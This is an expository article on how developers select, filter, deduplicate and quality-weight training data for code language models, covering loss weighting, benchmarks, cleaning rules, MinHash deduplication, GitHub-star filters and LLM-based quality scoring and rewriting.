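# Data selection and quality weighting for training code models

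## How code models are trained and what "informative" can mean

A code model is a large language model that reads and writes computer programs. Its developers train it by showing it existing code, measuring how badly it predicts that code, and adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the network, usually billions of them) so that it predicts slightly better. The training data therefore determines much of what the model can do. Public code is abundant but very uneven. It includes working libraries, homework, configuration files, machine-written boilerplate and many copies of the same tutorial. Data selection means choosing which of this material to train on, and quality weighting means making some of it count more than the rest.

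Data selection and quality weighting both require some idea of which examples are worth more. Developers often say they want "informative" examples, but the word can refer to how good a program is, how hard it is for a model, or how much training on it improves a model. These meanings are easy to confuse until one looks at the training process.

### The training stages

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model starts with random parameters and learns to predict the next token of raw text and code, where a token is a word fragment, a symbol or a run of spaces. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that ByteDance pretrained on 6 trillion tokens: one trillion from web pages about code and mathematics, then four trillion of curated code, then one trillion from longer and more carefully chosen documents. Training on the last trillion is called continued pretraining,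 which trains an existing model on the same prediction task with a smaller, more selective corpus.

An "example" in pretraining is usually one source file, but it can be larger. ByteDance also joined the files of whole repositories into single sequences, and turned 74 million commits (recorded changes to a project) into examples in which the model predicts the edit from the commit message and surrounding files.

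Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for all later training. The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which each example pairs a task with a written solution, such as a request for a function with the function itself. ByteDance used about 3 million such pairs, most of them written by other language models, and trained on the full set three times. Some pairs are very long. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that the developer Arcee drew much of its coding data from recordings of software agents at work, so one example may be an entire working session.

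Fine-tuning on a very small dataset can noticeably improve a model. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned general language models on 374 short Python tasks, which raised the share of test tasks solved by about 10 percentage points at most model sizes.

In reinforcement learning with tests, each example is a problem and its tests, without a supplied solution. The model writes several programs, which are run against the tests, and the update makes the passing programs more likely and the failing ones less likely. ByteDance used programming-contest problems, left out those it could not check automatically, and had the model make 16 attempts per problem at first and 32 later. It started this stage from the base model, after a short warm-up on worked solutions, because the fine-tuned version kept falling back into the patterns of its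 fine-tuning data. The stages therefore do not always run in sequence, and not every developer uses all of them. Of the 23 code models tabulated in the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), all had supervised fine-tuning and six had reinforcement learning.

The amount of data in each training stage limits how closely developers can examine each example before using it. With trillions of tokens, they can only score each file with a method that needs little compute. With a few million task-solution pairs, it is practical to run a teacher model (a stronger model that scores, rewrites or writes training data) on every pair. With some thousands of problems, they can have the model being trained attempt each one many times.

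### Loss and weight

At every position in a file the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.105. A probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, so a confident mistake is expensive. For a file x made of tokens x₁ to x_T, the next-token loss is the average over positions:

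ℓ(x) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power ℓ. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. Code tends to be predictable by this measure. Xing, Zeng and colleagues (2026) scored code samples with their own 1.1-billion-parameter model in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, and most had a perplexity below 4.

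Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, often computed only on the solution's tokens. In both stages, each training step computes the direction in parameter space that lowers the loss fastest and moves the model's parameters a small distance in that direction.

Weighting enters when the developer adds up the losses of many examples. Write ℓᵢ for the loss on example i and wᵢ for its weight. The total is

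L = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ

and each step follows the weighted sum of the directions that the individual examples favour. Filtering is the special case in which every wᵢ is either 1 or 0: the file stays in or it goes. Weights between and above those values allow finer judgements, for instance that a well-documented library should count three times as much as a stray script.

Many developers leave the loss formula unchanged and change the sampling instead. Suppose training draws one example at a time and draws example i with probability qᵢ. The average step then follows Σᵢ qᵢ∇ℓᵢ, where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i. A weighted loss with wᵢ = qᵢ gives the same step. In a large corpus, drawing one file twice as often barely changes the odds for the others, so it doubles that file's weight on average. The two methods still differ slightly, because doubling the weight gives one step of double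 strength, while doubling the sampling gives two ordinary steps at different times, and the model has already learned something from the first when it takes the second.

Only the ratios between weights matter for selection, since multiplying every weight by ten just makes the training steps larger. Removing some data under a fixed training budget therefore also increases the weight of the rest. If half the files are dropped, the training steps that would have used them are spent on the other half.

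Even "unweighted" pretraining favours long files. Developers normally average the loss over tokens rather than over files, so a file of 2,000 tokens gets ten times the weight of a file of 200. In reinforcement learning, a problem's weight depends on how often it comes up, but the model's pass rate on the problem also affects how much it can learn from it.

### Three senses of "informative"

Consider a short Python function that looks for a number in a sorted list by halving the search range again and again:

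```python
def find(items, target):
    """Return the position of target in a sorted list, or -1."""
    lo, hi = 0, len(items) - 1
    while lo <= hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) // 2
        if items[mid] == target:
            return mid
        if items[mid] < target:
            lo = mid + 1
        else:
            hi = mid - 1
    return -1
```

People may call this file informative because it is good in itself. The names make sense, the comment describes the behaviour, the algorithm is a classic and the code is correct. A quality score rates properties of the example itself, such as readability or teaching value, so it is the same whichever model the developer is training.

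The speaker may instead mean that the file is difficult for a particular model. Difficulty can be measured by the model's loss on the file, its pass rate if the file is posed as a problem, or a judge's rating. It depends on both the file and the model. In its first hours of training, a network assigns low probability to nearly every token of `find`, but after training on ten thousand binary searches, it could predict almost every token.

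Developers ultimately care about a file's usefulness for a target, which is how much training on the file improves the model at that task. This is informativeness in the strict sense, and it depends on the file, the model and the target together. Researchers approximate it with an influence score, the drop in loss on a set of target examples after one training step on the file. For example, `find` may help a good deal if the target is contest puzzles about sorted lists and the model is weak at them, but it probably does nothing if the target is drawing charts.

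Small changes to the program make the three differ. If `find` is left as it is and given to a strong model, its quality score stays high. But the training gradient on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. At p = 0.999 the gradient is a thousandth of its maximum, so training on a tidy file that the model already predicts this well changes the model very little.

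Now replace the loop with a table of 1,000 random digits. Loss shoots up, and for a reason no amount of training will cure. The average loss on any source of text splits into two parts:

average loss = H + KL

H, the entropy, is the randomness of the source. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Training can shrink only this gap. For uniformly random digits, H is ln 10, or about 2.30 per digit, and a model that gives every digit equal probability has a KL of zero. The model can still memorise this particular table, but that won't help it predict any other. A difficulty score based on loss measures the sum of H and KL, so it can't be used to separate them.

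Real files are less clear-cut. *Seed-Coder* reproduces a Python script that controls an LED display and consists mostly of a block of numbers. People struggle to make sense of it, but a pattern appears when they blank out the zeros and commas and view the page from a distance. A rule against "files full of numbers" would remove this script along with files that are only noise.

The last variation has no docstring, names its variables `a` and `b`, and consists of four bare lines that use `merge_asof`, a pandas function that matches rows of two time-ordered tables by nearest timestamp. Few judges would give this file a high quality score, and most of its tokens are easy to predict. But if the model has never seen `merge_asof` and the target includes lining up time series, the model can learn a missing skill from these four lines, and they may be worth more than a hundred polished copies of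 `find`.

Code can look high-quality and still be wrong. The same ByteDance report shows a neat, fully documented function that a reader skimming for structure would approve. The function should print a word for each range of temperatures, but it prints "Freezing" only if the temperature is both below 0 and above 1, which is impossible. It also labels 11 to 20 degrees "Very Cold" where its documentation calls for "Cold".

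Experiments suggest that these gaps are common. Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the educational value of code files from 1 to 5, then measured each file's influence on their own model. Averaged over target tasks, influence tended to fall as the rating rose from 1 to 4, although the pattern varied by task. Perplexity did not identify the helpful files either. For general instruction data, *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares ranking examples by difficulty with ranking them by how much each helps as a demonstration in the model's prompt. The rank correlations were 0.39 and 0.26, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. How much an example helps as a demonstration is only a proxy for how much it helps as training data, so this evidence is indirect.

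A text's usefulness also shifts as the model changes. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) sorted pretraining texts into five equal groups by perplexity and tracked how much each group contributed to training. The groups contributed about equally early and late in pretraining. In the middle, the hardest fifth rose from roughly 20% to 25% of the total, and the easiest fell to 15%. This shift is modest, and a developer who kept only the hardest fifth because of it would discard most of the contribution.

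### Pass@1 and the benchmarks

Calling data "useful for a target" requires a target that can be measured. For code, the usual method is to run the model's programs against tests. Comparing a program with a reference text works poorly because two correct programs may share few tokens. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that text-similarity scores for correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. Loss is also an imperfect guide. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) found no strong correlation between a model's perplexity and the correctness of its code.

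The standard figure is pass@1, the share of a benchmark's problems that the model solves with a single attempt each. Because one attempt is partly luck, Chen and colleagues generated n programs per problem, counted the c that passed, and estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. For k = 1, the bracket reduces to c/n, the pass rate on that problem, so pass@1 is the average pass rate. Pass rates can vary widely between problems. On three sample problems, Codex, OpenAI's early code model, had a pass rate of 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for undoing a simple text scrambling. Its pass@1 on those three alone would be about 36%.

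Most selection experiments report results on a handful of benchmarks:

- HumanEval contains 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues had people write by hand, because solutions to existing problems were already on GitHub; each has 7.7 tests on average.
- MBPP, from Austin and colleagues, contains 974 entry-level Python tasks, each with a short description, a solution and three tests, and sets 500 aside for testing.
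- HumanEval+ and MBPP+ keep the style of problem and add far more tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built the EvalPlus system that generates them and gave HumanEval 80 times as many; for MBPP+ the factor is 35, according to *DolphCoder* (2024).
- MultiPL-E, by Cassano and colleagues, translates HumanEval and MBPP into 18 further programming languages.
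- DS-1000 contains 1,000 data-science problems across seven Python libraries, which Lai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DS-1000*, adapted from 451 questions on the help site StackOverflow.
- LiveCodeBench collects new problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records each one's date. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, had 511 by May 2024.

The extra tests in EvalPlus matter because incorrect programs can pass a limited set of tests. For example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to return the sorted common elements of two lists, but its last line converted the result to a set, which loses the order. The function still passed the original HumanEval tests. Liu and colleagues found that the larger test suite lowered pass@k scores by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k, and changed the ranking of some models.

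LiveCodeBench dates its problems to address a different weakness, contamination, in which benchmark problems turn up in the training data. An evaluator can count only the problems that appeared after a model's training data ends. Jain and colleagues also found a group of models, mostly fine-tuned open ones, that did well on HumanEval but poorly on the newer problems. Memorization can raise scores considerably. In an earlier study by Lai and colleagues, Codex solved 72.5% of a sample of widely copied NumPy exercises, but 23.6% after the researchers changed what the exercises required without making them harder.

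The choice of benchmark can decide which training data looks best. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that a rival model scored slightly higher than the paper's own open model on HumanEval and MBPP but much lower on DS-1000. Training data filtered to improve performance on short puzzles could produce the same imbalance. Strong systems now score above 95% on HumanEval, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing small experimental models than leading ones.

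### What outsiders can see

Leading laboratories disclose little about their training data. ByteDance makes this complaint about the proprietary models of 2025 and says that many reports on open models only outline how developers processed the data. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on how flaws in training data relate to flaws in generated code, and found few studies that change one property of the data while holding the model fixed. When developers keep their sources secret, outsiders cannot trace a faulty output back to the training file that led to it.

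Most public evidence on data selection comes from models of roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters, partly because of cost. A fair test of a filter requires training at least two models that differ only in their data, and preferably repeating the comparison. Xing and colleagues pretrained their 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 560 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors, which is little enough for a university group to run such a test more than once.

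## Cleaning rules, duplicate removal and repository popularity

Most open training code comes from GitHub, the largest site for hosting software projects. There is so much of it that the first cleaning pass has to use little compute per file. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, a crawl released in 2026, lists 43.9 billion files from 224 million repositories, each the folder for one project. The corpus omits the contents of 28.3 billion of these files, for example because they are binary, exceed 5 MB or are not in a language that the detection software recognized.

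*The Stack* began in 2022 with 3.1 terabytes of code in 30 languages. Version 2 drew on Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, and had about 900 billion tokens. The training release of version 3 is much larger than either, with roughly 4.9 trillion tokens after cleaning and duplicate removal, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*.

### Screening and cleaning

Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe this first pass, which they call L1, in unusual detail in *UltraData-Code*. They first mark for removal anything in a dependency, cache or build folder, most files whose names begin with a dot, and files above 3 MiB. Then they check the text itself. A file fails if letters make up less than a quarter of its characters, if more than a quarter of its bytes are invalid in UTF-8, the standard text encoding, or if it contains a stretch of encoded data longer than 1,024 characters,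 such as an image saved as text. About 7.8 billion file records passed this screening. Later stages select algorithmic code and turn it into exercises.

The next step rewrites licence notices, personal data and passwords, then tests each file against limits that depend on its type. For many programming languages, no line may exceed 1,000 characters and the average line may not exceed 100, which catches code compressed for faster download. To find machine-generated files, the software searches the first 1,000 characters for phrases such as "do not edit". This check removed about 137 million files. Cleaning left 7.11 billion records.

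Some file types need their own cleaning rules. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a rule that keeps an HTML page only if its visible text has at least 100 characters and makes up at least 20% of the file. HTML shrank from 2,420 GB in the deduplicated corpus to 99 GB in the training version, while Java shrank only from 548 to 200 GB.

### OpenCoder's rules

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenCoder*, wrote more than 130 rules, compared with about 15 for the first two versions of The Stack. Some apply to any text, some to any code, and some to one of eight languages. Each rule computes a score for the file and compares it with a threshold:

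| What the rule measures | It removes the file if | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal characters | above 40% | Little program logic |
| Lines with an `assert` statement | above 40% | Probably a repetitive test file |
| Lines such as "TODO" or "FIXME" | above 1% | The model may learn to write placeholders |
| Python: `import` lines | above 30% | Little program logic |
| Python: functions per line | above 0.2 | Trivial functions or bad formatting |
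| Python: syntax parsing | the file does not parse | Syntax errors |

The last rule uses a parser, a program that turns source code into a tree of nested statements and expressions. It rejects a file with a missing bracket without running any code, but a Python 3 parser also rejects valid Python 2 code. ByteDance applied syntax parsers to many languages for *Seed-Coder* and reports that parsing and duplicate removal together cut the raw data by about 98%. That figure does not measure how much parsing helps a model. The SwallowCode dataset's developers measured that separately, along with the effect of a linter (a tool that flags bad style and likely errors).

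Huang and colleagues set the thresholds mostly by inspecting files. For each rule, they looked at the files that only that rule would remove, and dropped the rule if those files seemed worth keeping. They then used a strong language model to compute perplexity on a sample of the remaining files, and read those with the lowest and highest values. They took very low perplexity as a sign of trivial code and very high perplexity as a sign of text with no pattern to learn.

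In a comparison by Tu and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion further tokens averaged 25.2% on HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter versions when the tokens came from the resulting corpus, RefineCode, and 17.8% when they came from The Stack v2. But the two corpora also differ in their sources and duplicate removal, so the cleaning rules may explain only part of the difference.

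Tests of single rules have found smaller effects. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Python, Java and JavaScript, changing one filter at a time. One filter kept only files in which comments made up between 1% and 80% of the content, which removed about a fifth of the data. It raised pass@100 on HumanEval by 0 to 2 percentage points, depending on the language, but lowered it by 2 points on the Java version of MBPP.

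### Finding near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find with a hash function, which turns each file into a short fingerprint that is the same for identical files. Huang and colleagues found that nearly 75% of their files were exact copies of others. Hashing misses a copy with even one renamed variable, because changing a single character changes the fingerprint.

The usual remedy is MinHash. It starts by cutting each file into shingles, which are overlapping runs of, typically, five tokens. The similarity of two files is then the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in both together, known as the Jaccard similarity:

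J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose file A contains shingles P, Q, R and S, and file B contains Q, R, S and T. They share three of the five distinct shingles, so their Jaccard similarity J is 0.6.

Storing and comparing every shingle would cost too much, so MinHash estimates J from a short signature. A hash function gives each shingle a pseudo-random number, and the signature records only the smallest number in the file. Repeating this with five different functions might give:

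| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | h₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Q | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| R | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| S | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| T | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Smallest in A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Smallest in B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The signatures agree in three of five places, giving an estimate of 0.6. This works because every shingle in the combined set is equally likely to receive the smallest number, and the two minima agree only when that shingle is in both files. In this example each shingle is smallest exactly once, so the estimate is exact. In general, the standard error with k functions is √(J(1−J)/k). For J = 0.6, that is about 0.22 with five functions and 0.03 with 255.

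Even with short signatures, nobody can compare billions of files pair by pair. Banding avoids this by cutting each signature into b bands of r numbers and looking only at pairs that match completely in at least one band. A pair with similarity J does so with probability

1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

Tu and colleagues use 17 bands of 15 numbers. By this formula, the chance that a pair matches in at least one band is 8% at J = 0.7, 46% at 0.8 and 98% at 0.9. For Python they require three matching bands, which reduces the chance to about 2% at 0.8 and 71% at 0.9.

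Finally, the software links all matching pairs and treats each connected set of files as one group. If file A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in the same group even when A and C are not very similar.

Ben Allal and colleagues found that when they detected near-duplicates using single-token shingles and a similarity threshold of 0.85, about 20% of the flagged pairs were false matches, because unrelated programs use many of the same words. Switching to five-token shingles and a threshold of 0.7 removed a further 16% to 20% of files, and pass@1 on HumanEval rose by 1 to 3 points across the three languages.

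### What duplicates cost and how many to keep

If a corpus contains 100 copies of a file, that file gets 100 times the weight of a unique one, whatever its value. Each extra pass over it also teaches the model less about code in general and more about the file's exact wording. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) summarizes earlier evidence on exact repeats. When Hernandez and colleagues repeated 0.1% of a corpus 100 times, their 800-million-parameter model had the loss of a model half its size. Other studies in the same summary found that models memorize a passage more often as the number of copies grows. *The Stack* reports that removing near-duplicates from Python training data clearly improved the results of 350-million-parameter models in every experiment.

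It also matters whether duplicates are removed by file or by repository. From 486 million Python files, Huang and colleagues kept 33 billion tokens after removing duplicate files and 99 billion after removing only duplicate repositories. More than half of the larger set consisted of files with an exact copy elsewhere in it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller set did better on HumanEval and MBPP.

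Most pipelines keep one file from each group of near-copies, but Tu and colleagues keep half, rounding up. After they removed a further 472 million JSON and XML files that screening had flagged, this rule reduced the collection to 3.98 billion files. Python lost 45% of its cleaned files at this step and R lost 20%. A group of 1,000 near-copies still leaves 500, so much of its extra weight in the training data remains.

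The same paper compares the L1 Python data with Python from The Stack v3, whose training release keeps one file per group. After 10 billion tokens of continued pretraining, the averages were 25.2% for L1 and 29.0% for The Stack v3. The two corpora also differ in crawl and filters, so the gap can't be attributed to the retention rule, but the result gives no reason to prefer keeping half.

Deduplication also requires choosing which file to keep from each group of duplicates. Chopra studied this choice for corpora that include every past version of a file, as some newer training sets do. In 306 sampled repositories, the median history held the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code. A widely used deduplication script reduced this to about two, but the version it kept was out of date for about half of the files. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest before running the script raised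 the share of current versions to 94%.

### GitHub stars

GitHub users can give a repository a star, and developers have often treated the number of stars as a cheap sign of quality. Ben Allal and colleagues tested this in 2023 by keeping only files from repositories with at least five stars. This cut their corpus from 268 GB to 83 GB. They trained the same 1.1-billion-parameter model for 118 billion tokens on each version, and the starred data did worse on every measure of code generation (all figures in percent):

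| | HumanEval pass@1, all / starred | HumanEval pass@100, all / starred | MBPP pass@1, all / starred | MBPP pass@100, all / starred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 10 / 8 | 35 / 30 | 23 / 18 | 54 / 49 |
| JavaScript | 12 / 8 | 33 / 30 | 25 / 19 | 64 / 59 |
| Python | 12 / 10 | 36 / 31 | 27 / 24 | 67 / 63 |

The model trained on starred files was also worse at filling in a missing line. It was slightly better at writing descriptions of Python functions, which the researchers attributed to the larger share of Python in the filtered data.

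The selection itself probably did harm. Repetition is another possible explanation, since at three to four characters per token, a run of 118 billion tokens passes over 83 GB about four to six times, compared with fewer than two passes over the full corpus. But the gap on HumanEval opened early in training, before repetition could have mattered much.

Reduced diversity is a more plausible explanation for why filtering by stars hurts performance. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1.5-billion-parameter models and the same five-star threshold, and the filtered data again gave worse results. The model trained on it had a lower training loss because popular code was easier to predict, but a plot of the files by similarity showed that the filter had shifted the distribution and reduced its diversity.

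Developers also star repositories for reasons other than code quality. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018) reports that they do so to show appreciation, to bookmark a project or because they use it. A star count applies to a whole repository, so a careful algorithm and a throwaway script in the same project get the same score. Most projects also have few stars. *Sampling Projects in GitHub for MSR Studies* (2021) reports that fewer than 5% of Java repositories have ten or more.

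Star thresholds are still in use. In *daVinci-LLM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) required ten stars for the GitHub code they crawled themselves, as evidence of "demonstrated community adoption". After OpenCoder's filters, this code supplied 187 billion of the 598 billion tokens in the code pool. The pool also included GitHub code from another dataset and synthetic examples, which may restore some of the variety that the threshold removes.

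ByteDance used a stricter popularity filter for the commit data in *Seed-Coder*, requiring repositories to have at least 100 stars, 10 forks (copies made by other users), 100 commits and 100 days of activity. About 140,000 repositories qualified. The commit data was meant to help the model learn from edits, and a busy, maintained project may well have more instructive edits than an abandoned one. The SantaCoder experiment used finished files, so it doesn't settle whether this filter helps.

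A safer use of stars is to choose among near-identical files. OpenCoder, The Stack v3 and UltraData-Code all prefer the copy from the more popular repository, which doesn't remove original code from unpopular projects.

### What rules cannot see

The temperature function from *Seed-Coder* that can never print "Freezing" passes every rule in the OpenCoder table. It parses, and it is a single function of nearly 30 lines with no imports, placeholders or hexadecimal data. Detecting the fault requires comparing the code's behavior with its documentation.

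Rules also remove good files. One "TODO" comment in an otherwise sound 90-line file exceeds the 1% limit. If two of the four lines in the `merge_asof` script are imports, the file fails the 30% limit, even if the model being trained has never seen the function. Looser thresholds would keep both files but also let through more of the material the rules are meant to remove.

Experts don't always agree on what a rule should do. *Seed-Coder* gives the example of class templates with long comments. Some programmers think the comments help a model learn what each part is for, while others think they crowd out code. Experts also disagree about short files that consist only of calls to a library, which look trivial but show how people use it. For this reason, ByteDance kept only a few basic rules and had a language model judge the rest.

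## Scoring files for quality with a language model, and rewriting them

A language model can compare a file's code with its documentation, which fixed rules cannot do. But running a large model over billions of files would cost too much, so developers usually have a teacher model rate the quality of a sample, then train a much smaller model to predict the teacher's ratings for the remaining files.

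### From educational value to Stack-Edu

The method goes back to phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter Python model from Microsoft Research. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that much of the public code in random samples was poor teaching material. Many files made little sense without other files from the same project. Others only defined constants or configured windows and buttons. Algorithms were often buried in complex, badly documented functions, and some topics were far more common than others.

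"Textbooks Are All You Need" used GPT-4 to rate about 100,000 files for their "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". An existing code model turned each file into a list of numbers summarizing its content. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then learned to predict the rating from those numbers. This classifier reduced 35 billion tokens of Python files and StackOverflow posts to about 6 billion. A highly rated file contains short, documented functions for the distance between two vectors, while a low-rated one sets up a text-editor plugin by initializing more than a dozen variables.

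A 350-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered data levelled off at 12.19% on HumanEval after about 200 billion tokens. The same model trained on the filtered data reached 17.68% after about 76 billion, despite repeating the same 6 billion tokens roughly 12 times. Of HumanEval's 164 problems, it solved 29 instead of 20. The finished phi-1 scored 50.6%, but filtering explains little of that. The largest gain, from 29% to 50.6%, came from fine-tuning on exercises written by GPT-3.5.

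HumanEval problems also involve writing short functions that match a description, much like exercises for a student learning basic coding. The experiment therefore can't distinguish files that are better training material in general from files that happen to suit this benchmark.

*SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 15 languages to build Stack-Edu, a compact code corpus for training a small general-purpose model at Hugging Face. The team used Meta's Llama 3 70B to rate files from 0 to 5 for educational quality, and trained a separate classifier for each language on 500,000 samples. They kept files that scored at least 3, or at least 2 for Java, which reduced the corpus from about 450 billion tokens to 125 billion.

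The classifiers reproduced the teacher's choices imperfectly. Most had an F1 score above 0.7 at the cutoff of 3. F1 combines precision, the share of files kept by the classifier that the teacher would also have kept, with recall, the share of files the teacher would have kept that the classifier also kept. If both are 0.7, the teacher would have rejected 30% of the files the classifier keeps.

To test the filter, Ben Allal and colleagues took their 1.7-billion-parameter model after 3 trillion tokens of mostly web text and trained it on 200 billion tokens of code, divided evenly among the languages. The scores below are for HumanEval in Python and its MultiPL-E translations in the other three languages:

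| Language | Tokens before filtering (billions) | Tokens after (billions) | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 50.6 | 21.8 | 20.7 | 25.6 |
| C++ | 69.7 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 24.8 |
| JavaScript | 45.3 | 11.1 | 18.2 | 22.4 |
| Java | 45.6 | 42.1 | 17.6 | 22.7 |

The Java row is odd because Java kept 92% of its tokens and still gained about 5 points, as much as Python, which kept 43%. The model trained on all the languages together, so the Java score probably rose because of better code in the other languages. The rows therefore don't measure the effect of filtering each language separately. The team also chose the cutoffs based on results on these benchmarks, which makes the reported gains somewhat optimistic.

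### Seed-Coder's scorer, step by step

ByteDance gave a scorer of this kind most of the filtering work in *Seed-Coder*. The company first sampled 222,066 files from 21 languages, about 27,000 of them in Python and 7,000 to 10,000 in each of the others. DeepSeek-V2-Chat, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, read each file, wrote a short explanation and gave a score from 0 to 10. Its instructions covered four qualities:

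- Readability: useful comments, good names and consistent formatting.
- Modularity: functions and classes that each do one job, with none that is overlong.
- Clarity: little repetition, few leftover debugging messages and no large blocks of disabled code.
- Reusability: no syntax or logic errors, little hard-coded data, and complete functions that other projects could use.

Before considering any of these, the teacher had to give a file zero if it was mostly configuration or data, contained almost no logic, or was generated by another program. Taken literally, this rule would probably also give zero to the LED-display script from the same report, because that script is mostly numbers.

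ByteDance compared DeepSeek-V2-Chat's ratings with those of GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-33B. The three models' ratings largely agreed, apart from some differences over which files should get a zero. This suggests that the ratings don't depend much on the choice of teacher, although three models can share the same biases and all be wrong about what helps training.

Next, ByteDance trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict the scores. Because the model outputs a number instead of a pass or fail, the developers could decide later how much to remove. They ran it over all their GitHub data and dropped roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of files, which left about one trillion unique tokens in 89 languages. The scorer had seen no rated examples in 68 of those languages. ByteDance chose this small cut to preserve diversity. Earlier filters removed much more, with phi-1's keeping about a sixth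 of its tokens and Stack-Edu's a little over a quarter.

On 1,178 test files, the scorer missed the teacher's rating by 0.91 points on average. That figure mostly reflects the common ratings, so ByteDance also computed the average error separately for each of the eleven possible scores and then took the mean of those eleven figures:

class-averaged error = (1/11) Σᵢ (average error on files that the teacher scored i), for i = 0 to 10

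This came to 1.37 points. The two measures can differ a lot. Suppose 90 files have a true score of 7 and an average error of 0.5, while 10 files have a true score of 0 and an average error of 3. The overall average error is 0.75, but the average of the two classes' errors is 1.75. *Seed-Coder* reports that zero-score files remained hard to recognize, which matters for a filter meant to find the worst tenth of files.

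The score also favored tidy presentation. ByteDance used a similar 0-to-10 scorer on web pages about code, after a fast text classifier had picked out candidates from a web archive. Documentation sites and online shops tended to score high because their pages follow a standard layout. The shops may have been among the candidates because only 45% of the pages the classifier selected were about code. Forums scored lower, despite containing valuable material, because discussions are messy. ByteDance corrected for the bias by setting different cutoffs and sampling rates for different kinds of site.

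ByteDance also favored documented code when it selected 130 billion tokens of "high-quality" data for continued pretraining. It trained another fast classifier to find this data, using about 100,000 good examples from each source. The bad examples deliberately included near misses, such as files with high quality scores but no comments or docstrings, so the classifier learned to reject undocumented code even when it scored well. It would probably have rejected a terse file that shows an unfamiliar library function, like the `merge_asof` script.

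### How much scoring adds to rules

For its own filter, *Seed-Coder* offers only a plot of benchmark results during pretraining, with minimal rules on one curve and model scoring on the other. Qin and colleagues provide a better test in *daVinci-LLM*, from March 2026. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, score code by ByteDance's criteria, and compared the result with rule-based filtering over 500 billion tokens of training:

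| | Rules only (%) | Model scoring (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.43 | 54.70 | +0.27 |
| EvalPlus | 48.58 | 48.39 | −0.19 |
| MBPP | 42.40 | 45.80 | +3.40 |
| Code average | 48.47 | 49.63 | +1.16 |

Nearly all of the average gain comes from MBPP. Qin and colleagues suggest that a model learning basic programming benefits more from clear examples than one learning harder material. This is plausible, but HumanEval is also fairly basic and hardly moved. A gain on only one of three benchmarks could also be partly due to chance. At most, the experiment shows that scoring helps a little when rules have already cleaned the data.

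The two earlier filters showed larger gains, perhaps because they removed far more data and were tested on smaller models. Another possibility is that such scores measure the wrong thing, as Xing and colleagues' comparison of educational ratings with influence suggests.

### SwallowCode: from filtering to rewriting

In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) used a language model to improve code files, rather than only choosing among existing ones, and measured the effect of each step. Their dataset, SwallowCode, contains 16.1 billion tokens of Python.

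The main experiments started from Llama-3.1-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and continued its pretraining for about 50 billion tokens. Code made up 8 billion of these, and each code sample was used at most once. The other 42 billion, mostly Japanese and English text, were the same in every run.

The team started with 41 million Python files from a subset of The Stack v2. A syntax check removed about a tenth of them. The team then ran pylint, a linter that rates a file from 0 to 10 according to how many of its style and error rules the file breaks. Because some "Python" files contained little except text, the team lowered each rating in proportion to the file's share of comments. Removing everything rated below 7 eliminated another third of the files.

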